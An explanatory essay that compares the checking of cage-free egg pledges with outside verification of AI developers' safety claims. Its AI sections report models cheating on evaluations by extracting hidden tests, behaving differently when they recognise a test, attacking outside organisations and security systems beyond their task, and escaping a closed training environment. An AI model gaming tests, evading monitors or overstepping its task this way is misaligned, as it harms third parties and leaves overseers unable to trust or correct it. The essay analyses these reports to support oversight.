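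Two marks on one carton may therefore rest on a single inspection. The department accepts UEP certification as proof for its own shield, and its staff are among the auditors who decide who gets UEP certification. In that case, the second mark does not independently confirm the first. According to the memo, some certifiers also issue their documents only for a whole company. If a company keeps some hens in cages and others out of them, such a certificate would not show which flock laid a given egg.

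### Keeping the eggs apart

Caged and cage-free eggs look alike, and many packing plants handle both. Telling them apart requires a chain of custody, the records that link an inspected farm to the eggs sold.

For eggs under the federal shield, the packer must write a segregation plan that covers storage, transport, processing and packing. A government grader who already works at the plant monitors whether staff follow it. If workers mix cage-free eggs with others, the whole lot can no longer carry the label. Packers may move eggs to a lower category but not a higher one, so free-range eggs can go into cage-free cartons but not the reverse. These rules and checks don't cover the hotel's liquid egg, or its shell eggs if the case has no shield.

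In the European Union, the code on an eggshell gives a digit for the housing type, two letters for the country and a number that identifies the farm. A code beginning 2-DE, for example, marks an egg from barn hens in Germany. National authorities register the farms, so an inspector can trace an egg from a shop to the building it came from and check how the hens there are kept. German shoppers can type the code into a public website and see the farm's name. Since November 2024, farms have generally had to stamp eggs themselves, though member states may grant exceptions. Before that, the packing centre could do it, so an egg might travel some distance before anyone recorded what kind it was.

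American eggs don't carry a housing code on the shell as European eggs do, so an outsider cannot trace one back to the hen house. Even in Europe, the code is useless once the egg is broken, and the only evidence of how the hens were housed for liquid egg is in the processor's records.

Humane Farm Animal Care checks those books with what it calls an input/output reconciliation. If a processor bought a million certified eggs in a year and got 50 grams of liquid from each, it could have made at most 50 tonnes of certified liquid egg. If it sold 60 tonnes as certified, at least 10 came from somewhere else. The inspector needs the purchase records, the sales records and a realistic yield. A processor that overstates its yield can sell uncertified egg as certified without the totals revealing it.

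Reconciliation cannot detect swapped eggs. A processor could send caged eggs to the hotel and the same number of certified eggs to an ordinary customer, and its totals would still balance. The same number of hens would live outside cages, but the hotel would have the wrong eggs. Certifiers therefore also ask processors to keep the two kinds of eggs physically separate on the production line. An inspector can check this directly on the day of the visit, but has only the log for other days.

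The California producers wanted to go further and discussed a national database that would hold each farm's egg output, number of hens and certifications, and track eggs across handlers and state lines. They suggested securing it with a blockchain, a shared ledger whose past entries are very hard to alter, though this would not prevent false entries from being made in the first place. The larger gain would come from recording one company's sales alongside the next company's purchases, so that a trader could no longer show different figures to each side. According to the minutes, the United Egg Producers put their certification data on an online portal, but most agencies keep theirs private because of the industry's concerns about confidentiality.

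### A fraud, and whether a laboratory could have caught it

A British case shows why matching both sides of a trade matters. In 2010 a court jailed Keith Owen, who ran a Worcestershire business called Heart of England Eggs, for three years. Between 2004 and 2006 he had passed off about 100 million battery eggs as free-range or organic, and supermarkets had sold them to the public. He reportedly made about £3 million. The EU's housing codes were compulsory in the United Kingdom at the time, but Owen traded in the middle of the supply chain, where he could use false paperwork to sell one kind of egg as another without the farms that supplied him having to lie.

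Press coverage at the time credited government inspectors and ultraviolet light with exposing him. A newly laid egg is damp, and if it rolls across the wire floor of a cage, the wires leave faint lines that show under an ultraviolet lamp. The method is cheap and an inspector can use it in a warehouse. However, eggs from aviaries with wire flooring may also have lines, and a hen that lays on a mat in an enriched cage may leave none. American packing plants wash their eggs, which probably removes much of the evidence. The method also doesn't work on liquid egg, which has no shell.

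Laboratories can also analyse an egg's contents. The ratios of carbon and nitrogen isotopes in the egg, and the pigments in its yolk, reflect what the hen ate. These tests are best at identifying eggs from organic hens, which eat different feed, or from hens that actually forage outdoors. They are much worse at distinguishing cage-free eggs from caged ones, because a barn hen and a caged hen may eat the same feed.

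A test would have to be very accurate before a buyer could rely on it alone. For example, a test might be right 95% of the time for both caged and cage-free eggs, in a market where 1% of batches sold as cage-free are really caged. Out of 1,000 batches, 10 are mislabeled, and the test flags 9 or 10 of them. It also flags 5% of the 990 correctly labeled batches, or about 50, so about five out of six flagged batches would really be cage-free. Inspectors can still use such a test to decide whose records to check first.

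### The hotel group's own percentage

When the eggs reach the hotel, the evidence that they are cage-free consists of a product code and a description on an invoice. The distributor relies on the packer or processor, which relies on the farm. The hotel can ask for the certificate behind any delivery, as careful purchasing departments do, but outsiders can't because the invoices and the supplier's assurances aren't public.

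The hotel group then adds up its purchases. Outside organisations offer to check food businesses at this stage, but they mostly check something narrower than the pledge. NSF certifies menu items at hotels and restaurants as made with cage-free eggs. The businesses send in recipes, labels and a list of approved egg suppliers, which NSF reviews remotely. It requires on-site audits of farms and packers but not of kitchens. A list of suppliers wouldn't show that a chef buys caged eggs from a local wholesaler when the usual delivery is late. Humane Farm Animal Care lets a restaurant apply once it buys at least one major ingredient, not necessarily eggs, from certified sources. Neither service would confirm a statement such as "72% of our eggs worldwide are cage-free".

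Counts of how many companies have had their cage-free figures checked by a third party are hard to find. Campaigners' data cover whether companies publish a figure. Compassion in World Farming, which publishes the annual EggTrack report on companies' progress, encourages businesses to include yearly figures in their normal reporting. In the 2022 edition, 175 of 232 companies reported progress, and those 175 had moved 79.1% of the way to cage-free on average (Compassion in World Farming, 2022). If the 57 companies that did not report had bought no cage-free eggs, the average across all 232 would have been about 60%. An outside check of the 175 companies' figures would not show what the other 57 bought.

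According to Faunalytics, campaigners can confirm a company's claim to have gone cage-free by reading what it has published, asking a supplier whether it sells the company cage-free eggs, or relying on a third-party audit. A supplier's confirmation comes from outside the company, but the supplier knows only about its own sales, not what the company buys from others. The Better Chicken Commitment includes third-party verification among its five conditions, but the ordinary cage-free pledge doesn't require it, so a company can say it has met the pledge without an outside check.

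An accountant could audit the percentage without much difficulty by taking the full list of a company's egg purchases for the year, drawing a random sample of those marked cage-free, and asking for the certificate behind each. If 300 sampled purchases all had valid certificates, the accountant could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the purchases marked cage-free lacked one, because a 1% fault rate would produce a clean sample of that size only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Getting a complete list is harder. Franchised hotels often buy their own eggs, and if they don't send the invoices to head office, those purchases can't be sampled.

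Cost also doesn't look like much of an obstacle for farms. The United Egg Producers' comparison puts certification fees at $4,100 per million hens for its own members and at $26,600 and $55,266 under the other two schemes. At about 280 eggs per hen a year, even the most expensive scheme comes to less than a quarter of a cent per dozen.

### Credits

The checks described so far try to link each claim to physical eggs, but a cage-free credit deliberately separates them. A farmer raises hens without cages in a place where few customers will pay extra for that, and sells the eggs as ordinary eggs. A company that can't easily get cage-free eggs for its own hotels or shops pays the farmer for a certificate covering a given number of those eggs, and keeps buying caged eggs locally. Renewable-energy certificates work similarly, in that a factory can pay for wind power that someone else uses.

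Cage-free credits are quite new among large food buyers. *Global Cage-Free Egg Fulfillment Rate Jumps to 92%* (Sarfas, 2025) reports that Compass Group was the first company to commit publicly to using them, for emerging markets, and that Aramark soon followed. Lagardère Travel Retail, which has more than 4,900 shops and food outlets in airports, stations and similar places, then became the first to count credits towards a completed pledge. The Open Wing Alliance (2026) announced in a press release that Lagardère had met its promise of 100% cage-free eggs worldwide. In Asia, the company reported 62% physical cage-free eggs and 38% credits.

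So hens in cages presumably still laid 38% of the eggs that Lagardère used in Asia. Whether this counts as keeping the pledge depends on its wording and on what one wants pledges to do. A campaigner who cares how many hens live in cages may be content, since Lagardère has paid for as many cage-free eggs as it used, but a traveller who chose the omelette because of the announcement might object that its eggs could have come from caged hens. Both can judge for themselves because Lagardère published the split and not just "100%".

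A checker faces different questions once eggs and claims travel separately. Segregation at the packer no longer matters for these eggs. Five other things do:

- The farm exists and its hens live outside cages, which takes an audit like any other.
- The farm has not sold credits for more eggs than it produced.
- Each credit counts once. Someone must keep a register and cancel the credit when a company uses it.
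- Nobody else claims the same eggs.
- The payment made a difference, so that the hens would not have been cage-free without it.

Double counting can happen without anybody forging a document. Suppose a farm lays a million cage-free eggs and sells a million credits to a multinational. It then sells the eggs to a local hotel, truthfully describing them as cage-free. Both buyers have accurate paperwork, but together they report two million cage-free eggs when the farm laid only one million. To prevent this, the credit scheme has to forbid the farm from selling eggs as cage-free once it has sold the credits for them, and an inspector has to check the farm's ordinary sales invoices as well as its credit sales. The Open Wing Alliance, which had worked with Lagardère on the result it was announcing, calls the company's credits "credible", but its release does not name who issued or checked them.

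The last condition is the hardest to verify, because nobody can observe what a farmer would have done without the money. A farm that went cage-free years ago to supply a luxury hotel could sell credits on its spare eggs without changing how it farms. Schemes could limit credits to recently converted barns, but that would exclude farmers who converted early.

### The national flock as a ceiling

Government figures on hen housing provide a check that does not depend on any company's paperwork. The US Department of Agriculture publishes estimates of how many laying hens live outside cages, and EU governments report their hen numbers to the European Commission by type of housing. Apart from imports and stored egg products, companies together can't truthfully claim to buy more cage-free eggs than cage-free hens lay.

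Compassion in World Farming reported that 34.8% of the US hen flock was cage-free in 2022. A more recent United Egg Producers breakdown in Poultry Times adds up to 42%, including 7 percentage points for organic, and Faunalytics cites 46%. These are shares of hens rather than of eggs, which are what pledges cover, but Our World in Data (2025) uses one as a stand-in for the other and expects them to differ by less than 10%.

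Faunalytics compares its 46% figure with one researcher's estimate that 75% of American hens would have to be cage-free by 2025 for companies to keep their pledges. Even if every cage-free egg went to a company with a pledge, the supply could have covered at most 46/75, or about 61%, of what those companies had promised to buy. Using the Department of Agriculture's older estimate of 70%, the maximum is about 66%. The true figure must be lower, because many cage-free eggs go to buyers without pledges, including small grocers in states that ban the sale of caged eggs. These national figures are enough to be confident, without checking companies' invoices, that American companies have missed a good part of their pledges.

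The ceiling also limits how much companies can lie in total. If ten companies each bought a tenth of the country's eggs and all claimed to be 100% cage-free, more than half of their claimed purchases would have to be false, because only 46% of the flock is out of cages. But no one could tell from the total which companies were lying. All ten might be exaggerating, or four might be honest while the other six exaggerate.

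The sum is harder to do in practice because companies tend to publish percentages rather than numbers of eggs. Credits complicate it further. If a company buys credits from one country and uses them against caged eggs in another, the second country's cage-free flock no longer limits what the company can claim there. The relevant limit is then the combined cage-free flock of every country in the scheme. Worldwide, only about 16% of hens are cage-free, according to Faunalytics.

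National flock statistics can't reveal a false claim by one modest buyer. A hotel group that uses 3 million eggs a year needs about 11,000 hens, out of a national flock of roughly 300 million. If all 11,000 were caged and the group reported 100% cage-free eggs, the official statistics would look the same.

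## What outsiders can check about an AI developer's safety claims

An egg auditor works from a written standard, inspects the barn with the farm's permission, and can use the packing plant's records to trace the eggs in the carton back to that barn. Anyone checking an AI developer's safety claims needs the same four things: an agreed standard, something to inspect, permission to inspect it, and assurance that the company releases the same system that was inspected. AI developers can provide some of this, but they mostly decide how much.

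### The developer's own report

The public's main source on a model's safety is its system card, which the developer writes. A card typically reports the model's scores on ability tests and how often it refuses harmful requests, assesses whether it behaves as intended, and lists the developer's safeguards. Some of the tests come from outside the company. For example, in its June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reports the best result yet on a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan that measures how well a model resists hidden malicious instructions. But the developer still chooses which tests to run and which results to publish.

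Anthropic's system cards and risk reports run to hundreds of pages, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has conceded that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). He gave this as a reason to let outside evaluators work inside the company.

System cards also change after publication. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 opens with a list of corrections made in the two weeks after its release. Most are trivial, such as changing a score from 70.7% to 70.6%, but one affects a safety commitment. The card had said the commitment covered "all future models" more capable than Opus 4.5. Anthropic changed this to "all future frontier models", which excludes smaller models, to match its promise in the earlier card. Outsiders can spot the change only because Anthropic published the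 list.

Farms under the same egg certification scheme face the same published checklist, but nobody has written an equivalent for AI developers. OpenAI wants each large training run to have a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable, like those aviation and nuclear regulators expect. But its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls this an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making a safety case as rigorous for AI would be hard. OpenAI also told reporters that no standards yet exist for evaluators who work inside a developer, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

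### Which model the testers get

Every visitor to a barn sees the same barn, but people testing an AI model may see different behaviour depending on the system around it. That system can include a system prompt (standing instructions that the developer places before the user's message), classifiers that block some requests and answers, and monitors that can stop a task. In its card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports that the model handled harmful requests better on the company's website, where the system prompt contains safety instructions, than through the programming interface (API) without a system prompt.

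So testers need to know which version they have. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, lists what OpenAI gave it for an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June. It had API access to the final model and to a "railfree" version, apparently one with safeguards removed. It could also read the model's raw chain of thought, the working notes the model writes before it answers, which ordinary users don't see in full. OpenAI supplied written answers about its safety practices and told METR about incidents inside the company.

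A tester needs the model without safeguards to measure what somebody could do after stealing the weights or getting round the classifiers, and with safeguards to measure what a member of the public could do. OpenAI notes in *Path to Astra* (2026), its September 2026 announcement about GPT-6 Astra, that its results reflect the access it gives to vetted security workers, not the default version. That is the sensible version to test for dangerous abilities, but the results don't describe what most customers would get.

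Researchers with only ordinary access to a model are subject to its safeguards, which can interfere with their tests. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), Astra's safeguards may mistake legitimate work for misuse. When that happens through the API, the task stops, so the researcher can see that something interfered. Anthropic built a safeguard into Claude Fable 5 that makes it less effective at helping people develop rival frontier models. Anthropic says this intervention "will not be visible to the user", in a passage a reader quoted in the Hacker News thread *System Card*. If a university group tested how well Fable 5 designs a training pipeline and found it mediocre, the group couldn't tell whether the underlying model was mediocre or the safeguard had reduced its performance.

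Government institutes have tested models since 2024 under voluntary agreements with developers. The best known are Britain's AI Security Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation. They can receive a model before its release and with safeguards switched off, as the British institute did with Astra. Access depends on the developer's goodwill, and testing time is often short. When a model is nearly ready for release, testers may have only days or weeks with it, while users will have months to find what the testers missed.

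### Models that never get a card

Developers publish system cards when they release models, so a model kept for internal use doesn't normally get one. In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's systems broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI describes the model mainly responsible as "an internal-only research model" that it never meant to release. Someone who had read every system card OpenAI had published would not have learned that this model existed.

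OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before each move to the next stage. The company's Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, and a committee of the board of the OpenAI Foundation oversees them. Both bodies belong to OpenAI, so these are first-party checks on models that no customer has seen. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* adds that the early stages matter because a model still in development may not have finished its safety training.

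Tests shortly before release can't reveal much about any of this. METR worried that later models might learn to evade the company's monitoring instead of learning to behave. It wrote that a traditional pre-release evaluation couldn't rule this out, because doing so "requires deep access to internal systems".

### One evaluation, three answers

Even a tester with good access can fail to get a usable number. To measure a model's "50% time horizon", METR gives it over a hundred coding tasks that take skilled people from a few minutes to a day, then estimates the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. A horizon of two hours means the model completes about half of the tasks that would take a person two hours.

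When METR tried this on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same set-up. In one task it used a submission to get information about the hidden tests that would grade it. In another it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The result depended almost entirely on how METR scored these attempts.

| How METR scored cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
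|---|---|---|
| As failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Suppose, for example, that the model attempts ten tasks that each take a person 16 hours, and it solves four honestly, cheats on four and fails two. If METR counts cheating as failure, the model succeeded 40% of the time, and its horizon is below 16 hours. If METR drops the cheated attempts, the model succeeded on four of six, or 67%, and its horizon is above 16 hours. Counting cheating as success gives 80% and a still longer horizon. In the actual evaluation, the cheating seems to have been concentrated on the long tasks, since METR says that dropping the cheated attempts removed all data for several of the most informative ones. That is why the middle interval reaches 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

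Counting cheating as failure seems fair, because a model that cheats hasn't shown it can do the task, but it may understate a model that could have finished honestly. Counting it as success credits the model with skills it may lack, though finding a flaw in the grading system is also a skill, and a worrying one. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that the lowest figure puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, and the highest is nearly seven working weeks.

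METR called none of the three figures robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, because the long-term trend and other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, suggested that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. The conclusion may well be right, but METR, the independent evaluator, relied partly on the company's evidence because its own test had not produced a robust result. In an earlier evaluation, of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR was able to give a best estimate of 162 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes.

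Two testers can also disagree about the same pair of models. OpenAI simulated the tests that had led to the Hugging Face attack and set traps to see whether a model would target the surrounding security systems instead of doing its task. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 56% of tests and Astra in none, and OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date. Later that month, the UK's AI Security Institute reported results from its own simulation, run with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. A pre-release version of Astra completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

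Both results can be true because the settings differed. Completing an attack also takes skill as well as inclination, so a more able model may score worse on the institute's measure without being more inclined to misbehave. But a reader who had only OpenAI's figures would think that Astra had stopped overstepping. Egg auditors sometimes disagree about a borderline barn, but it would be surprising if one found no cages and another found them in nearly a third of the building.

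In November OpenAI published the perplexity of its models over time as a simpler yardstick. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. A model that assigned a probability of one in ten to every word that came next would have a perplexity of 10. OpenAI suggests basing common limits on this figure, together with other evaluations. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), the values come from OpenAI's internal code, and third parties can't verify them. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that laboratories can't easily compare their figures and that the measure misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. The score also depends on the text being predicted and on how the developer splits it into units, so two honest companies could publish figures that aren't comparable.

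### Models that recognise a test

A week's notice of an audit doesn't give an egg producer time to rebuild a barn, but an AI model can change its behaviour without any notice if it can tell from a task's wording that it is being tested.

In September 2025 Apollo Research, a London group that studies deception in AI systems, published an experiment with OpenAI. The researchers trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3. The trained models also wrote more often in their chain of thought that they were probably being tested, and the researchers found that this awareness lowered the rate. Some of the improvement therefore probably came from the models recognising the test, though the researchers couldn't determine how much.

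Researchers could study this because the models wrote down their suspicions that they were being tested, but later models may not. Anthropic reports in the Opus 4.6 card, quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, that the model can often distinguish a test from real use even when it doesn't put this into words. METR found "substantial situational awareness" in GPT-5.6 Sol.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of situations it takes for real and in 0.5% of those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 80% of tests, the testers will measure

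0.8 × 0.5% + 0.2 × 5% = 1.4%

and if a later version recognises 95% of them, they will measure about 0.7%. The model would seem to have become twice as safe, although its conduct in real use had not changed. This is also why METR took some comfort from GPT-5.6 Sol's open cheating. It reasoned that if OpenAI could catch overt misbehaviour, it would probably catch worse tendencies too, and that a future model with far fewer visible faults might be more worrying because it could have learned to hide them. The argument is reasonable, but it leaves a developer in an odd position, since neither a bad result nor a clean one would settle whether its model is safe.

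### Who declares a threshold crossed

In practice the developer also decides when its model has crossed a capability threshold. OpenAI's framework puts a model at the Critical level for cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, without human help.
- It can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

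OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, that it could not rule out that Astra was at this level. On 1 September it announced that Astra had reached the level, the first of its models to do so. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of the test material in training, so it built a private version from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on that version too, and found and used two previously unknown flaws in the process. In expert-led assessments, it broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system.

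Outsiders can confirm a small part of this. OpenAI said it was reporting the two new flaws to the software's maintainers, who can check whether they are real. The maintainers can't see how much human help the model had, which the threshold depends on. OpenAI doesn't name the experts or publish their reports. Its summary of its finding echoes the first of the two conditions, which requires exploits in "many" systems. The expert assessments it describes cover one browser and one operating system, so OpenAI had to use some judgement to conclude that the model could exploit "many". The AI Security Institute's later results support the view that Astra is a dangerous attacker, but the institute was measuring something else and did not assess whether Astra met OpenAI's threshold.

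In its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, also from September, Anthropic judged that the model has reached one weapons threshold but not the next. Its June card for Mythos 5 was similar. Anthropic wrote that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged that it had not crossed the threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic made these judgements itself, and outsiders have less to go on than with Astra, because no software maintainer can look at a flaw and confirm it, and the evidence consists largely of questions and answers about weapons, which nobody should publish.

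A developer's claim that a threshold has been reached seems more trustworthy than a claim that it has not. Declaring a threshold reached brings drawbacks for the developer, including a later release and safeguards that annoy customers. That makes the claim more believable, much like Aramark's report of 68%, although "too dangerous to release freely" is also good advertising. Declaring a threshold not reached avoids those drawbacks, and the claim is harder to prove because a tester who fails to get a dangerous answer may not have asked in the right way. Outside testers with limited time should therefore focus on claims that a threshold has not been reached.

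The company also judges whether its own safeguards are adequate. When OpenAI announced that Astra had reached the Critical level, it said the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm for release". In its tests, Astra refused 91.5% of disallowed cyber requests designed to get round its training, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra did not refuse about one in twelve, and the case for release depends on classifiers and monitors catching those. OpenAI promised more detail in the system card.

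### When the public finds out

Outsiders who can't watch a developer at work have to rely on being told when something goes wrong, and in 2026 they sometimes weren't told for months.

| Incident | When it happened | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models breach outside organisations during tests | From April | July |
| Google's Gemini enters the systems of three companies | May | September |
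| AI agents' activity on a portal of Medicare, the US health insurance programme | June | September |
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | 16 July |
| An OpenAI research model gets out of its closed training environment | 20 September | By 25 September |

The delay before disclosure includes the time the developer took to notice the incident and the time it then took to report it. Outsiders usually see only the total. The Hugging Face case is the exception, because the victim noticed the attack. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. If Hugging Face hadn't investigated and spoken up, the delay might have been as long as in the other cases. Disclosure was also quick in September, but by then lawmakers and reporters were watching OpenAI closely.

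A system card leaves out any incident that the developer hasn't found or isn't ready to disclose. Anthropic published its card for Mythos 5 on 9 June, after the first of its test breaches and seven weeks before it disclosed them. Mythos 5 was one of the models involved, but readers in June had no way of knowing about the breaches. In its September card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic cites increased uncertainty after the recent incident disclosures and links to a partly redacted risk report.

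The five incidents in the table are far from a full list. Since July OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). California's attorney general has sued the company and alleges 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported in November. No court has yet tested that figure, but it does suggest that a public count of incidents depends as much on disclosure as on safety, and that a developer with a short list may only have disclosed less.

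### Whether anyone could confirm a pause

Some developers say they have already held models back, and OpenAI claimed twice in 2026 to have paused training. It disclosed the first pause, a two-week halt to certain frontier training, after it had ended, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), dated 18 August. The pause was also partial. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs and evaluations were continuing by then, while the largest planned reinforcement learning runs (training by trial, error and reward) stayed on hold. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August and announced the restart four days later.

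The second pause began on 20 September, after a model exploited a configuration error to get out of the offline copy of the web in which OpenAI now trains its models. In a 23 October statement carried by ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), OpenAI said it had resumed on 1 October. So the pause lasted 11 days, but anyone who relied on OpenAI's announcements would have believed for another 22 days that it was still going on.

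OpenAI also decided for itself when it was safe to restart training. It had teams of its own agents attack the closed environment, and fixed the ways they found to escape from virtual machines and reach the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying it had found no route that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which is candid but much weaker than saying there was no route.

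An outsider would have few ways to confirm such a pause. Data centres use a lot of electricity, and satellites can sometimes detect their heat, but the same chips that train a model can also serve customers or run experiments. During the September pause, OpenAI used some of its computers to run the agents that were attacking its defences, so a meter on the power line would probably have shown little change. Release dates wouldn't reveal an 11-day pause either, because companies routinely delay models for longer than that for commercial reasons. An employee could leak the truth, but the company can't offer the possibility of a leak as evidence that it paused.

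In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), dated 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text, for its next model. According to the passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), the delay would last at least six weeks, "from November to January", and was meant to improve alignment and the security of the weights. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted it. Anthropic would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January, according to *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (UNN, 2026).

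To verify that Anthropic delayed pretraining, an outsider would have to confirm both the original plan and the actual start date. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a skeptical commentary, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when pretraining starts. A company could claim an earlier date than it had really planned, start on its real schedule, and describe the difference as caution. Cage-free credits have the same weakness, because a buyer can't observe what the farmer would have done without the money.

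There is some evidence that Anthropic did not invent its delay. Tech Trenches notes that the company had already mentioned a delay of "more than a month" in the prospectus it filed on 26 October before selling shares to the public, where a false statement carries legal risk. Tech Trenches takes this as reason to believe that there was some delay, but points out that the dates still come from Anthropic. Securities law gives outsiders this check only on companies that sell shares. Because the law protects investors rather than the public, a pause that didn't affect profits might never appear in a filing.

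Developers could make a pause easier to confirm by announcing it when it begins, defining what it covers, and stating beforehand what would end it. For a delay, a company could give its training schedule to an auditor months ahead. Or it could publish a cryptographic hash of the schedule, a short code computed from the document that would no longer match if anyone changed a word. When the company later released the schedule, anyone could confirm that it was the original, though not that the company had ever meant to follow it. To confirm that training had stopped, someone would need records of which jobs ran on which chips and would have to check them against the hardware, as an egg inspector checks deliveries against the number of eggs shipped. Evaluators placed inside a company might be able to do this.

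Competitors need such checks as much as the public does. InfoCom reports that OpenAI described its September pause as a costly choice, made without knowing whether other laboratories held themselves to comparable standards. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asks governments to help with monitoring and coordination so that safety can keep pace. A company that can't tell whether its rivals have paused has a reason not to pause, or to pause only briefly.

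### The reasons for keeping outsiders out

Developers give several reasons for limiting what outsiders see, and some are good. The most serious is that a model's weights could be stolen, because every person with access to them is a risk. But testers rarely need that access. METR worked on GPT-5.6 Sol through the API, while the model ran on OpenAI's computers. Last summer, METR and another safety nonprofit, Redwood Research, spent three weeks examining OpenAI's internal monitoring. Each sent one researcher, and OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers, who used company devices that "never left the premises", according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. Such arrangements are awkward, but they show that security limits how outsiders can inspect a developer more than whether they can.

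Developers also worry that evaluators will pass trade secrets to rivals. Accountants and patent lawyers address this concern with confidentiality agreements, and METR thinks it reasonable for a developer to check a report for accidental disclosures. Such checks become a problem when they also let the developer control the conclusions. METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its post on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR says it did not change its conclusions or tone because of OpenAI's review, but OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion that relied on private information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the work as "robust formal oversight". After the summer review, OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public received a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive material, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed.

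Outside evaluators can get better terms for publishing their findings. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, quotes the agreement that Apollo Research announced in November. Under it, OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, "but not simply because a finding is unfavorable", and Apollo may explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. This protects OpenAI's secrets while letting readers know that something was withheld. Egg certifiers disclose less, since they keep their inspection reports private.

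A third reason for secrecy is to prevent misuse. Detailed results on weapons or hacking could guide an attacker, and a model without safeguards is itself dangerous. This is a strong argument against publishing such material or giving an unguarded model to anyone who asks, but a much weaker one against giving the model to a government institute or a vetted nonprofit. OpenAI has given such models to both. Secrecy also helps keep tests valid, because later models may learn the answers to a public test in training, which is why OpenAI built its private set of V8 flaws. But nobody else can repeat a test that only the developer holds, so the obvious choice to hold secret tests is a body that doesn't sell models.

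Bird flu gave egg producers a comparable reason to keep visitors out. During outbreaks, the US Department of Agriculture let its inspectors use live video but still required an inspection. AI developers can reasonably ask evaluators to work under similar restrictions, but evaluators currently need the developer's permission for any access.

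## What public trackers of the two kinds of pledge have found

A tracker is a public record, maintained by outsiders, of which companies have kept which pledges. Egg campaigners have run theirs for years, and the largest covers thousands of pledges. The AI trackers are newer and cover a couple of dozen companies at most. The people who run either kind seldom get inside a barn or a laboratory. They mostly sort what companies have published, so their results depend a good deal on how they treat a company that has published nothing.

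### How the egg trackers sort companies

The Open Wing Alliance lists pledges in a public database called Chicken Watch and reports each year on those whose deadlines have passed. Its *Cage-Free Egg Fulfillment Report* (2022) classifies each of these pledges as "Fulfilled", "Reporting" or "Not Reporting". "Reporting" means the company has published partial progress, and "Not Reporting" means it has published nothing about whether it kept the pledge. A company that is 99% cage-free and one that is 5% cage-free both count as "Reporting".

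According to Faunalytics, a pledge counts as "Fulfilled" once the company publicly announces that all the eggs in its products and operations come from cage-free farms, so an announcement on the company's own website can be enough.

Compassion in World Farming's EggTrack instead averages the percentages that companies publish and leaves out companies that publish none. The average in its 2022 edition was 79.1%. The two methods can give very different results for the same companies. If four out of ten companies report 100%, two report 50%, and four publish nothing, the Alliance would put the fulfilment rate at 4 out of 10, or 40%. EggTrack's average would be (4 × 100 + 2 × 50) / 6, or about 83%.

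Sinergia Animal, a campaign group that works mainly in Latin America and Asia, looks at what companies disclose about Asia and found that 57 of 95 (60%) disclose no verifiable progress there. A company that publishes a good figure for Europe but none for Asia would still be counted among the 57.

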